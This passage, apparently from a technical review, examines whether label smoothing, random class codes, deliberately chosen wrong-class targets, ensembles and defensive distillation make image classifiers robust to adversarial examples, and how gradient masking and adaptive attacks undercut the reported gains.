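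A direct test of robustness would take little compute. It would train the same architecture with uniform smoothing, redrawn soft values and redrawn flips, all at the same α, with several runs of each, and it would need strong attacks. All three schemes train the network toward the same logit gaps, so redrawn values would probably raise accuracy under FGSM about as much as uniform smoothing does. Fu and colleagues reduced a uniformly smoothed network's accuracy to 0.15%, and redrawn values would most likely fail in the same way. Only the gradient noise could prevent that, and there is no evidence yet that it does.

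### Values that stay with a picture

If the random values stay fixed for each picture, the network can memorise them. Suppose two similar cat pictures both have a target of 0.7 for cat, but one has 0.2 for dog and the other has 0.03. To fit both, the network needs a logit gap between cat and dog of ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 on the first picture and ln(0.7/0.03) = 3.15 on the second. If no colour value differs by more than 0.1 between the pictures, the L1 norm of the gap's gradient must reach at least 1.90/0.1 = 19 somewhere on the line between them. Uniform smoothing sets the same target gap for both pictures, so fitting it requires no slope between them. Memorising random values can therefore make the network more sensitive to small changes in the picture, which a defence is meant to prevent.

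The correct class is still cat in both targets, so the network does not have to give a wrong answer to match them. Fixed flips are much worse in this respect. With α = 0.1 and ten classes, about 9% of the pictures each have a wrong label that stays the same on every pass, and a large enough network will eventually learn it. If the flips are redrawn on every pass, a cat picture has its correct label about 91 times in 100 passes and each wrong label about once, so there is no particular wrong answer to learn.

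Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, prove that this can make a classifier vulnerable even if its test accuracy stays high. Suppose that n small balls of radius ρ, each containing pictures of only one class, cover a share c of all pictures, and that a random picture falls in any given ball with probability at least b/n. Someone collects m training pictures and flips each label with probability η. The chance that a given ball contains no flipped picture is at most

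(1 − ηb/n)ᵐ ≤ exp(−mηb/n)

If m is at least (n/ηb) ln(n/δ), this chance is at most δ/n, so with probability at least 1 − δ every ball contains a training picture with a flipped label. A classifier that fits the training set perfectly gets that picture wrong. Every other picture in the ball is within 2ρ of it, so an attacker with a limit of 2ρ can fool the classifier on a share c of all pictures. With 100 equally likely balls that cover all pictures, 1% of labels flipped and δ = 0.01, about 92,000 training pictures are enough.

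They tested the idea on a deliberately simple problem, making 4,000 training pictures by adding Gaussian noise to one MNIST picture of a 0 and one of a 1. Then they flipped some of the labels and trained a network. When the pixel noise was very weak, the network could not distinguish the pictures with flipped labels from the others, so it could not memorise those labels, and the error under a 400-step PGD attack stayed low. With more pixel noise, the network memorised the flipped labels, and the adversarial error rose sharply even where the ordinary test error stayed close to zero. This is good evidence that the damage comes from memorising the flipped labels, not merely from having them in the data.

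In the network's internal features, most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training pictures of the opposite class, which fits this explanation. There were far fewer adversarial examples early in training, when the network had fitted the correctly labelled pictures but not yet the mislabelled ones. On the full MNIST set, adversarial error again rose much faster than ordinary test error as the share of random labels grew.

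Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, remove the assumption that each ball contains only one class. They show that, with enough training data, any classifier that fits random label flips must be vulnerable on at least a quarter of the pictures in the region considered. But they estimate that this guarantee requires about 10⁷⁸⁴ pictures for MNIST at ρ = 0.2, while the effect already appears with 50,000. They also construct a case in which a classifier fits the flips and stays robust almost everywhere, which proves that the guarantee cannot be much improved without further assumptions.

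Real networks are therefore more vulnerable than the theorem requires. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that this is because a network fits a wrong label by giving wrong answers across a broad region around the mislabelled picture, when an isolated point would have been enough. In the CIFAR-10 results they cite from earlier work, an attack caused 80% error at ε ≈ 0.004 with 10% of labels flipped, and at only ε ≈ 0.001 with 70% flipped. Both values of ε are far below the usual 8/255.

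Uniformly random flips are also an unusually harmful kind of label error. Paleka and Sanyal found that they made a 34-layer network more vulnerable to PGD than human annotators' mistakes did at the same error rate, which was about 9% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human mistakes was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels. People tend to mislabel unusual pictures, which have few neighbours for the wrong label to affect, whereas random flips also mislabel typical ones.

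Sanyal and colleagues point out that removing noisy labels is not enough to make a network robust. Fitting wrong labels also doesn't always make a classifier vulnerable. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit noisy labels and still come close to the best possible robustness if the perturbations are moderate.

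Adversarial training may also make flipped labels harder to memorise, though the evidence is weaker than it first looks. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training digits, or 9,000. An ordinary network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one disagreed with 997, 994 of them on randomised digits. But if the random labels were drawn evenly from the ten classes, about 8,100 of them would be wrong, and the adversarially trained network would then have fitted about 7,000 of those.

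### A random code for every class

Fixing the values per class avoids contradictory targets for similar pictures. All cat pictures share a target such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.07, 0.03), and the network can fit it without memorising individual pictures. At the optimum, the cat logit is then 1.25 above dog, 2.30 above ship and 3.15 above truck. Uniform smoothing with the same 0.7 for cat puts the cat logit 1.95 above each of the other three.

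An attacker needs only one wrong class, so the smallest logit gap matters most. Uneven values on the wrong classes always make that gap smaller than uniform values would, because the largest of them is above their average. They could still help if the gradient gap towards the nearest class shrank even more, but there is no reason to expect that from a random assignment. Targets that favour particular classes for a reason, like those Goibert and Dohmatob designed, are a different proposal.

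The published experiments with random class codes go further and use targets that are not probabilities. In *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, Saito and Roy (2018) gave each class a codeword of 128 random numbers between −1 and 1, drawn once before training. They trained the network's 128 outputs to match the correct class's codeword under squared error, and the network predicted the class whose codeword was nearest to its output. They also trained a control with one-hot targets and squared error, which separates the effect of the loss from that of the code.

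The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The limit of ε = 0.1 is about three times the usual one, and all the attacks are white-box.

| Attack | One-hot, cross-entropy | One-hot, squared error | Random codewords, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| FGSM | 19.3% | 66.6% | 60.4% |
| PGD, 40 steps of 0.01 | 4.1% | 60.8% | 83.9% |
| Iterated FGSM, 10 steps of 0.05 | 4.2% | 24.0% | 39.0% |

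Accuracy is 83.9% under PGD but only 60.4% under a single step of FGSM, so PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 23% of the pictures. This is strong evidence of gradient masking. An attack with ten long steps lowers accuracy further, to 39.0%. The two iterative attacks can move a picture similar total distances (0.4 and 0.5), so the longer steps probably make the difference, as they did against smoothed networks.

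Much of the apparent gain also comes from the loss function, since squared error with one-hot targets already raises accuracy under PGD from 4.1% to 60.8%. Under the long-step attack, codewords give accuracy 15 points higher than the one-hot control on CIFAR-10, but lower accuracy on MNIST (42.9% against 49.0%) and Fashion-MNIST (8.9% against 17.6%). At ε = 0.2, the CIFAR-10 advantage shrinks to four points.

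A random code may change the geometry very little. The distance between two random codewords of this length is about 9.2, with a standard deviation of only 5%, so the classes are almost equally far apart, as they are with one-hot targets. This fits Saito and Roy's finding that codewords of 64, 256 or 1,024 numbers gave much the same robustness.

The code does change how well standard attacks work. The Carlini and Wagner attack assumes that each output belongs to a class and that the largest output determines the prediction. This is false for a codeword, so Saito and Roy wrote a version that compares distances to the codewords. With this version, the success rate for making the network predict a particular wrong class rose from 36.8% to 85.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.6% to 71.5% on MNIST.

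Saito and Roy take the attack's remaining failures as a sign of robustness, since the same attack always succeeded against the ordinary network. But this attack has no fixed perturbation limit and can turn the picture into a perfect example of the target class, so a complete search should succeed nearly every time. The failures are more likely due to the attack's limitations. They also found that squared error gave up to three times smaller bounds on how strongly each layer can amplify a change. That comparison used one-hot targets, so it doesn't show whether codewords have the same effect.

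Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Categorical Label Representations for Image Classification*, tried much larger codes. Some of their networks learned to output a spectrogram, a picture of the sound of a voice saying the class name. Others learned to output a shuffled spectrogram, a pattern of overlapping Gaussians or a matrix of uniform random numbers. Each class had one fixed matrix of 64 × 64 values, and the network predicted the class whose matrix was nearest to its output. The best of these codes lowered clean accuracy only slightly. A 110-layer network scored 92.7% on CIFAR-10 with spectrograms and 93.2% with ordinary labels.

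Under attack, spectrograms, shuffled spectrograms and Gaussian patterns did consistently better than ordinary labels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Random matrices did about as well as those three, so the gain did not visibly depend on the labels' meaning. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to high entropy, meaning that the values within a label vary widely. They mainly compare these labels with a matrix that has the same number in every position, which did worse than the other matrices. But such a matrix is equivalent to a single number, so the classes lie along a line, and an output moving from one end to the other has to pass every class in between. This arrangement is a simpler explanation for the matrix's poor results. A short random vector was about as robust as the large matrices, so size did not cause the gain either.

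The attacks were too weak to establish robustness. Chen and colleagues used only FGSM and a five-step version of it, and they present the results as curves. Their largest perturbation limit was 0.3 on rescaled images, or about 15/255 in the usual units. The untargeted attack on a matrix network pushes the output away from the correct matrix, in any of 4,096 directions, without aiming at a wrong one. An attack on the difference between the distances to the correct matrix and the nearest wrong one would follow the network's decision rule. Chen and colleagues also changed the loss and trained the matrix networks three times as long. They did not include a one-hot network with the same loss, the control that explained much of the gain in Saito and Roy's experiment. Gradient masking remains the most likely explanation until someone attacks these networks with longer runs, restarts and methods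 that don't use gradients.

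## Does it help to choose the wrong-class values deliberately?

Random assignment favours some wrong classes over others only by chance. A designer could instead deliberately raise the values of particular wrong classes to try to block an attacker. Researchers have proposed several rules for doing this, but most of them train the network towards the same logits as uniform smoothing. The reported gains come mainly from tests against weak attacks, and stronger attacks have broken several related defences that replace the target or the loss.

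### Four places to put the probability

Goibert and Dohmatob write every soft target as

q = (1 − s) y + s q′

where y is the one-hot target, s is the probability taken from the correct class, and q′ is the distribution that receives it. They propose four choices of q′:

- Uniform: every wrong class gets 1/(K − 1). This is ordinary label smoothing, with s = α(K − 1)/K.
- Adversarial: the class with the lowest logit gets everything.
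- Boltzmann: wrong class k gets exp(−zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−zⱼ/T), where the sum runs over the wrong classes.
- Second-best: the wrong class with the highest logit gets everything.

The last three depend on the network's current logits, so a picture's target changes during training. The adversarial rule comes from a game in which an opponent chooses the target that maximises the loss but must leave at least 1 − s on the correct class. Because the loss is linear in the target, the opponent's best move is to put all of s on the least likely class. If that is the correct class, the target stays one-hot. The Boltzmann rule also favours unlikely classes, because of its minus sign. It is close to the adversarial rule when the temperature T is low and to the uniform rule when T is high.

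The table applies the four rules to one cat picture with five classes, s = 0.1 and T = 1.

| | Cat | Dog | Deer | Ship | Truck | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Probability | 0.826 | 0.112 | 0.041 | 0.015 | 0.006 | |
| Uniform target | 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.54 |
| Adversarial target | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| Boltzmann target | 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.064 | 0.64 |
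| Second-best target | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |

The adversarial rule has the same optimum as uniform smoothing, although its targets here look very different. Truck has a probability of 0.006 and a target of 0.1, so training raises the truck logit. Once truck is no longer the lowest, the target moves to whichever class is. This continues until all four wrong logits are equal, when the loss is exactly the uniform one. The best logit gap is therefore the same, about 3.6 in the example. The Boltzmann rule also has this optimum at any temperature, provided that training treats the target as fixed at each step, because it gives larger targets to classes with lower logits. The three rules differ only in how strongly they push each logit before reaching the optimum.

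The second-best rule has a different optimum, in which the strongest rival sits at a gap of ln((1 − s)/s), or 2.2, and training pushes the other wrong classes away without limit. The rule therefore narrows the gap that an attacker most needs to close. Goibert and Dohmatob note that the added penalty resembles a hinge loss (a loss that rewards a wide margin) with its sign reversed.

They support the general idea with a two-class model in which feature j has mean +μⱼ for one class and −μⱼ for the other, with variance σⱼ². They prove that the linear classifier most robust to changes of up to ε gives feature j a weight proportional to

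sign(μⱼ) · max(|μⱼ| − ε, 0) / σⱼ²

so it ignores any feature that an attacker can cancel out. In simulations with 10 and 100 features, classifiers trained with adversarial smoothing resisted attacks better than the classifier that is optimal on clean data. This is some evidence for smoothing in a simple setting, but not for any particular rule. With two classes there is only one wrong class to receive the probability.

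### Results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Goibert and Dohmatob tested the rules against four white-box attacks: FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. BIM repeats small FGSM steps, starting from the unmodified picture. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the picture, steps to the nearest decision boundary and repeats. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner have no fixed perturbation limit. The table gives accuracy at s = 0.1, with ε = 0.2 on MNIST and 0.05 (about 13/255) on the other two datasets. The CIFAR-10 network is an 18-layer ResNet and the others are LeNets.

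| Dataset and attack | One-hot | Uniform | Adversarial | Boltzmann | Second-best | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 49.8% | 76.4% | 73.2% | 74.1% | 69.5% | 95.2% |
| MNIST, BIM | 11.4% | 70.0% | 61.4% | 64.5% | 35.9% | 94.0% |
| MNIST, DeepFool | 5.0% | 18.3% | 29.9% | 31.4% | 14.2% | 57.1% |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 2.6% | 4.6% | 4.2% | 4.6% | 12.8% | 44.2% |
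| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 9.0% | 34.5% | 36.5% | 34.6% | 15.9% | not run |
| CIFAR-10, BIM | 0.3% | 14.2% | 16.7% | 14.2% | 2.1% | not run |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 3.6% | 4.9% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 3.7% | not run |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 1.5% | 8.7% | 9.8% | 8.9% | 17.3% | not run |
| SVHN, FGSM | 19.5% | 47.2% | 45.8% | 44.2% | 37.5% | 47.5% |
| SVHN, BIM | 11.7% | 42.1% | 40.8% | 39.3% | 26.5% | 41.9% |
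| SVHN, DeepFool | 3.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| SVHN, Carlini–Wagner | 3.1% | 4.4% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 6.2% | 0.0% |

Uniform smoothing beats adversarial smoothing in seven of the twelve rows, which is consistent with the two having the same optimum. Goibert and Dohmatob recommend the adversarial and Boltzmann rules as defaults but find no major differences overall. They suggest T = 0.001 for the Boltzmann rule, which makes it almost identical to the adversarial one. At that temperature, a class whose logit is 0.01 above the lowest gets e⁻¹⁰ times the probability of the lowest-logit class. If they used that temperature in the tables, the differences between the Boltzmann and adversarial columns mostly reflect chance variation between training runs. That variation can be large. On CIFAR-10 with a LeNet at s = 0.4, the Boltzmann network reached 62.2% accuracy on clean pictures and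 the adversarial one only 14.8%.

The second-best rule does worst of the four under FGSM and BIM on all three datasets, as expected from its narrower gap, but best under Carlini–Wagner. However, the Carlini–Wagner results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN are weak evidence. Goibert and Dohmatob explain in a footnote that they ran too few iterations there to save time, and that more "would have broken the models". On CIFAR-10 with the smaller LeNet, Carlini–Wagner reduced every smoothed network to at most 1.4% accuracy.

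Other results suggest that the attacks often failed to find adversarial examples that existed:

- On CIFAR-10 with a LeNet, BIM left the uniformly smoothed network with 13.1% accuracy at ε = 0.05, and with 12.8% at both 0.2 and 0.4. At 0.4 an attacker can erase most of the picture. The one-hot network fell to zero.
- On MNIST with a LeNet, moving only 0.005 of the probability raised accuracy under BIM at ε = 0.4 from 0% to 81.5%. The adversarially trained network scored 49.8%.
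- DeepFool left 68.3% accuracy on a uniformly smoothed linear classifier. Its linear approximation is exact for such a classifier and it has no perturbation limit, so it should succeed almost every time.

The networks were not tested against PGD with random restarts, attacks that target each wrong class in turn, black-box or transfer attacks, or AutoAttack, which appeared a year later. Such attacks defeated Fu and colleagues' uniformly smoothed network. The adversarial and Boltzmann rules aim at the same logits, so they would probably do no better. The benchmark was also fairly easy to match, since the adversarial training used only three PGD steps. However, smoothing had little effect on clean accuracy, which stayed within one point of the one-hot ResNet's 88.6% on CIFAR-10 under all four rules at s = 0.1, and the comparison networks took 3 to 15 times as long to train.

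### A target taken from the loss gradient

Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, arrive at a similar target from the attacker's side. They attack the picture and its label together during training. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target's entry for class k is −ln pₖ, which is largest for the least likely class. The exact solution for the label would put everything there, as the adversarial rule does. They instead share the probability according to how much each wrong class's gradient exceeds the smallest one. A difference between two of these gradients is just a difference between two logits, so the rule becomes

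qₖ = s (z_top − zₖ + γ) / Σⱼ (z_top − zⱼ + γ)

where z_top is the highest wrong logit, the sum runs over the wrong classes, and γ is a small constant such as 0.01. In the cat example with s = 0.1, dog gets 0.0002, deer 0.017, ship 0.033 and truck 0.050. If the wrong-class gradients are equal, every difference is zero, only γ remains, and each wrong class gets s/(K − 1). That is uniform smoothing.

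The amount s also varies from picture to picture. Wang and Zhang move as much probability to the wrong classes as they can while keeping the correct entry at least β times the largest wrong one. With ten classes and β = 9, s can range from about 0.1, when one wrong class takes nearly all of it, to 0.5, when all the wrong classes are equal. As before, training pushes the wrong logits together, so the method's targets approach uniform smoothing with s = 0.5.

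Wang and Zhang compared one-hot, uniformly smoothed and gradient-based targets on CIFAR-10. They trained all the networks on images altered by a one-step attack towards the most likely wrong class. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, accuracy was 43.4% with one-hot targets, 53.3% with uniform smoothing at s = 0.5 and 55.3% with the gradient-based target. Most of the gain therefore came from softening the target, and only two points came from choosing the wrong-class values. Those two points are uncertain, because the gradient-based target averaged 54.6% over three training runs. Wang and Zhang do not report such an average for uniform smoothing, or results for it under attacks that run longer than 20 steps or use the margin loss.

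Stronger attacks also reduced the method's lead over standard adversarial training, from 7.0 points to 3.6. When the attack changed from 20 steps on cross-entropy to 200 steps on the margin loss, the gradient-based network's score fell from 54.6% to 51.7%, while the standard network's rose from 47.6% to 48.1%. The score of their most robust network, trained for longer and on smaller perturbations, fell further, from 66.9% to 59.3% after 1,000 steps on the margin loss. As with Shafahi and colleagues' networks, this sensitivity to the choice of loss suggests that more varied attacks would lower the score further.

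### Flattening the wrong classes through the loss

Another way to control the wrong classes is to leave the target alone and change the loss. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, reward the network for spreading its wrong-class probability evenly. Let rₖ = pₖ/(1 − p_y) be wrong class k's share of the probability that the correct class y does not get. The loss is

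p_yᵃ · Σ rₖ ln rₖ / ln(K − 1)

where the sum runs over the wrong classes and the exponent a, usually 1/3, is a setting unrelated to smoothing strength. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, but the stated range of −1 to 0 fits this one.) The second factor reaches −1 when all the wrong classes are equal. The first gives it less weight while the network is still unsure of the correct class. On the cat picture in the table the loss is −0.64.

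When the wrong classes have equal probabilities, the guided complement entropy loss is −p_yᵃ, which keeps falling as p_y approaches 1. The loss therefore makes the gaps between the correct logit and the wrong ones equal, as label smoothing does, but sets no finite size for them. This makes it a rough test of whether equalising the wrong-class probabilities helps without any limit on confidence.

Choosing the wrong-class values deliberately barely helps against strong attacks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.04 (about 10/255), accuracy rose from 14.8% to 41.2% under FGSM, but only from 0% to 5.9% under 40-step PGD and from 0% to 0.8% under Carlini–Wagner. PGD with momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next, left accuracy at 15.4%. Raising the attack's limit fivefold reduced accuracy only to 12.7%, so the momentum attack was clearly failing to find adversarial examples that existed.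 Using the loss within adversarial training changed accuracy under PGD from 41.50% to 41.57%. The gain on clean pictures was more useful, with the error falling from 8.0% to 7.2%.

### Ensembles that disagree about the wrong classes

Several networks can vote on a picture, so that an attacker has to fool enough of them at once to change the result. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so ordinary voting helps little. Pang, Xu and colleagues train the networks to agree on the correct class but disagree about the wrong ones (*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, 2019). If one network ranks dog second for a picture of a cat and another ranks ship second, a change that makes the first network classify the cat as a dog may not fool the other.

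For M networks with an averaged prediction F, they minimise

Σ (cross-entropy of each member) − a H(F) − b ln D

Here H is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is larger when the probability is more spread out. D is the squared volume spanned by the members' vectors of wrong-class probabilities, each scaled to length 1. It is 1 when the vectors are at right angles and 0 when two members divide probability among the wrong classes in the same proportions. The constants a and b set the strengths of the two terms.

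The entropy term is label smoothing in another form. Pang and colleagues prove that with b = 0 the averaged prediction is even across the wrong classes, and that the correct class's probability p satisfies

1/p = (a/M) ln(p(K − 1)/(1 − p))

With their settings of a = 2, three networks and ten classes, p is about 0.59, so the ensemble behaves like a network smoothed at α ≈ 0.46. Adding the disagreement term leaves p unchanged, but each network then divides the rest among its own three of the nine wrong classes, with about 0.14 on each.

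An experiment on CIFAR-10 separated the effect of smoothing, produced by the entropy term, from that of disagreement. Under 10-step PGD at ε = 0.01, less than a third of the usual limit, an ordinary ensemble kept 23.4% accuracy. The entropy term alone raised this to 43.2%, and adding disagreement raised it to 48.4%, so smoothing accounted for about 20 of the 25 points gained. Under the strongest Carlini–Wagner setting, however, the entropy term added only 0.4 points (18.8% to 19.2%), and disagreement added another 6.4. Disagreement may therefore do something that smoothing does not, though the test is still mild.

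### What adaptive attacks left standing

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed an attack for each of thirteen published defences, including this ensemble, and circumvented them all. Many of the original tests had already used attacks meant to be adaptive, but these attacks usually came from work on earlier defences.

For the ensemble, they suspected that the original attacks had stopped too early. BIM, PGD and PGD with momentum are nearly the same method, so withstanding all three is little more evidence than withstanding one, and each had run for only ten steps. BIM also did more damage than PGD (46.6% against 48.4%), although the two differ only in their starting point. This is because ten steps of ε/10 cover a total distance of ε, which is enough to reach the edge of the permitted range from the centre but not to cross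 the range from a random start near the opposite edge.

They also found it suspicious that the ensemble seemed to beat adversarial training at ε = 0.02, by 30.4% to 27.8%, but the first figure comes from PGD and the second from BIM. The ensemble led by 31.0% to 27.8% under BIM and trailed by 30.4% to 32.8% under PGD.

Their attack on error-correcting output codes gives a clearer before-and-after comparison. Verma and Swami published this defence in 2019. It gives each class a string of 0s and 1s, trains a separate classifier to predict each digit, and picks the class whose string is closest to the classifiers' outputs. It resembles the random codewords that Saito and Roy tested, except that the digits are split among many networks. Because each digit divides the classes differently, Verma and Swami hoped that an attack on one classifier would not carry over to the rest.

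Verma and Swami reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 57% at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues took the second figure as a sign of gradient masking, because an attacker with a limit of 0.5 can turn every picture the same flat grey, and no ten-class classifier should then do better than chance. Rounding errors spoiled the gradients because the code squashed each output to between 0 and 1, took its logarithm, applied softmax and then took another logarithm for the attack's loss.

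Tramèr and colleagues removed the squashing and the first logarithm and switched to the margin loss, which cut accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starts per class, and counted the attack as successful if it worked at any of the 100 steps. This lowered accuracy to below 5%. Most of the reported robustness was therefore a numerical artefact unrelated to the codes.

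Another of the thirteen defences trains the network to place its features close to a fixed target vector for each class. The network's wrong logits were near −200 and its top logit near 0, which made cross-entropy a poor loss for an attack to optimise. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. An attack that moved the features directly towards each wrong class's vector, much as Saito and Roy had done with codewords, lowered it to below 0.5%.

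Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the evidence for these versions did not hold, but not that ensembles or codes can never help. Work on codes has continued. *Contrastive ECOC* (2025), for example, proposes learning output codes for adversarial defence. Such proposals need to be tested with an attack that targets the final decision and removes any unstable steps before it.

### Similar classes and dummy classes

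Label Smoothing++ takes the opposite approach to the adversarial rule. It fixes the correct class's value and lets the network learn how to divide the rest among the wrong classes, so that those similar to the correct class can get more. The aim is to generalise better to new pictures.

Giving similar classes larger target values may make the model easier to attack. Suppose the target for a cat image is 0.9 for cat, 0.07 for dog and 0.01 each for deer, ship and truck. The logit gap between cat and dog that minimises the loss is then ln(0.9/0.07), or 2.6, compared with 3.6 under uniform smoothing. Dog is probably also the class that an attacker can reach with the smallest change to the pixels. The smaller logit gap makes that attack easier unless the gradient gap shrinks in proportion, which the target does not ensure.

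Virtual Smoothing, proposed in 2025, avoids the choice between wrong classes by adding dummy classes that have no pictures and moving probability s to them. If V dummies share s equally, the best gap between the correct class and each dummy is ln(V(1 − s)/s), or 4.5 for ten dummies and s = 0.1. The real wrong classes have a target of zero, so training can keep widening the gap between cat and dog or truck, even though the network learns to be only 90% confident in cat.

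Like the other designs, this one leaves the gradient gap uncontrolled, so there is no clear reason for it to provide robustness without adversarial training. It also creates a new way for an attack to fail. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy over all the classes can move probability from cat to the dummy classes, lowering cat from 0.9 to 0.4 and raising the loss from 0.11 to 0.92. If the classifier ignores the dummy classes when predicting, it still predicts cat. A fair test would therefore use the margin loss over the real classes only.

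## How do a teacher's soft labels differ from label smoothing?

Label smoothing sets the wrong-class values by a rule, while knowledge distillation takes them from another network. A trained network, the teacher, classifies every training picture, and a second network, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 to compress a large network into a small one. Distillation briefly looked like a far stronger defence than label smoothing, but almost all of that strength came from a numerical side effect of how the student was trained rather than from the soft labels.

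### Two pictures of the same class

Label smoothing gives every picture of a cat the same target, so the target carries no information about the picture beyond its class. A teacher's probabilities differ from picture to picture. For example, a teacher might give one cat picture the logits used earlier (5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for the rest) and a second cat picture logits of 5 for cat, 2 for frog, 1 for dog and 0 for the rest.

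| Target | Cat | Dog | Frog | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1, either picture | 0.910 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Teacher at T = 1, first picture | 0.841 | 0.114 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Teacher at T = 1, second picture | 0.897 | 0.016 | 0.045 | 0.006 |
| Teacher at T = 2, first picture | 0.494 | 0.182 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Teacher at T = 2, second picture | 0.517 | 0.070 | 0.115 | 0.042 |

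The teacher's labels show that the first cat resembles a dog and the second cat resembles a frog. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 softens both labels but keeps the order of the classes.

The loss is the same in both methods. As *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* points out, a student that learns only from the teacher's labels minimises an ordinary cross-entropy, and only the source of the labels differs. *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020) covers the case where the student learns from the one-hot target as well. If λ is the weight on the teacher's labels, the gradient of the loss with respect to logit i is

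(1 − λ)(qᵢ − yᵢ) + (λ/T)(q̃ᵢ − p̃ᵢ)

where y is the one-hot target, q is the student's output, and q̃ and p̃ are the student's and teacher's outputs at temperature T. With T = 1 and a uniform p̃, this is label smoothing with α = λ. The paper therefore describes distillation as an adaptive version of label smoothing.

Sultan (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing*, compared training on a teacher's soft labels with label smoothing on four text classification tasks and found that in most settings they pushed the network's confidence in opposite directions. Smoothing always limits confidence, whereas students inherited their teachers' confidence, and a very confident teacher produces nearly one-hot labels.

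The difference also matters for robustness. Random values fixed for each picture can force a network to become steeper, because similar pictures get contradictory targets. A teacher's values come from a function that a network of the same design can represent, so fitting them requires no more steepness than the teacher already has, but it doesn't encourage the network to be less steep either. If a student matched its teacher on every possible picture, every adversarial example for the teacher would also fool the student.

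### Defensive distillation, step by step

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed distillation as a defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They used the same architecture for both networks, since they wanted robustness and not compression. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network on one-hot targets with its softmax at a high temperature T.
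2. Run every training picture through this network, still at T, and keep the output probabilities as new labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1.
3. Train a second network on the new labels, also at T.
4. Set the second network's temperature to 1 and deploy it.

They accept that, in theory, the second network should converge to the first, because the loss in step 3 is lowest when the two agree. But they expect a benefit in practice, because training is approximate and uses a limited number of pictures.

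To test the defence, they took 100 pictures from each dataset and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes. The table gives the success rate of their iterative pixel-by-pixel attack.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
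| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation needed no adversarial examples in training and changed clean accuracy by less than 1.4 points at any temperature. But at T = 1, where the second network still learns from a teacher's labels, the attack succeeded about as often as it did without distillation, so the high temperature produced nearly all of the gain.

### What the temperature does to the logits

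Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues explained the gain using the derivative of the softmax output with respect to a pixel. For fixed logits, this derivative contains a factor of 1/T, so a network's output changes less at high temperature when the input changes slightly. They expected the weights to preserve this lower sensitivity after step 4.

However, the logits grow during training. Softmax receives zᵢ/T, so a network at T = 100 needs logits 100 times larger than at T = 1 to produce the same probabilities. To match the first cat's label of 0.84 for cat and 0.11 for dog, it needs a gap of 200 between the cat and dog logits instead of 2. This growth cancels the factor of 1/T. Step 4 then removes the division by T but leaves the large logits in place.

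| After deployment at temperature 1 | Trained at T = 1 | Trained at T = 20 | Trained at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between cat and dog | 2 | 40 | 200 |
| Probability of dog | 0.11 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| Gap between cat and ship | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| Probability of ship | 0.006 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻²¹⁷ |

In the last column both wrong probabilities round to zero in single precision, and the gradient of the output vanishes with them.

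Measurements on real networks match this. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of a network's logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and to 482 with distillation at T = 100. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues had found that the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures at T = 100, compared with 8 pictures for the ordinary network, and took this as a sign of a smoother model. But step 4 only rescales the logits, so it cannot move a decision boundary, and any real robustness would have to come from the training in step 3.

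One of their reported numbers doesn't fit this account. They report that the CIFAR-10 network's highest probability averaged 0.72 at T = 1 and only 0.11, almost uniform, at T = 40, and use this to explain why higher temperatures brought little further gain. With ten classes, 0.11 at T = 40 corresponds to a logit gap of only about 4. A gap that small would leave softmax unsaturated after deployment, which is hard to reconcile with gradients below 10⁻⁴⁰. They may have computed these probabilities by raising the temperature of a network without retraining it.

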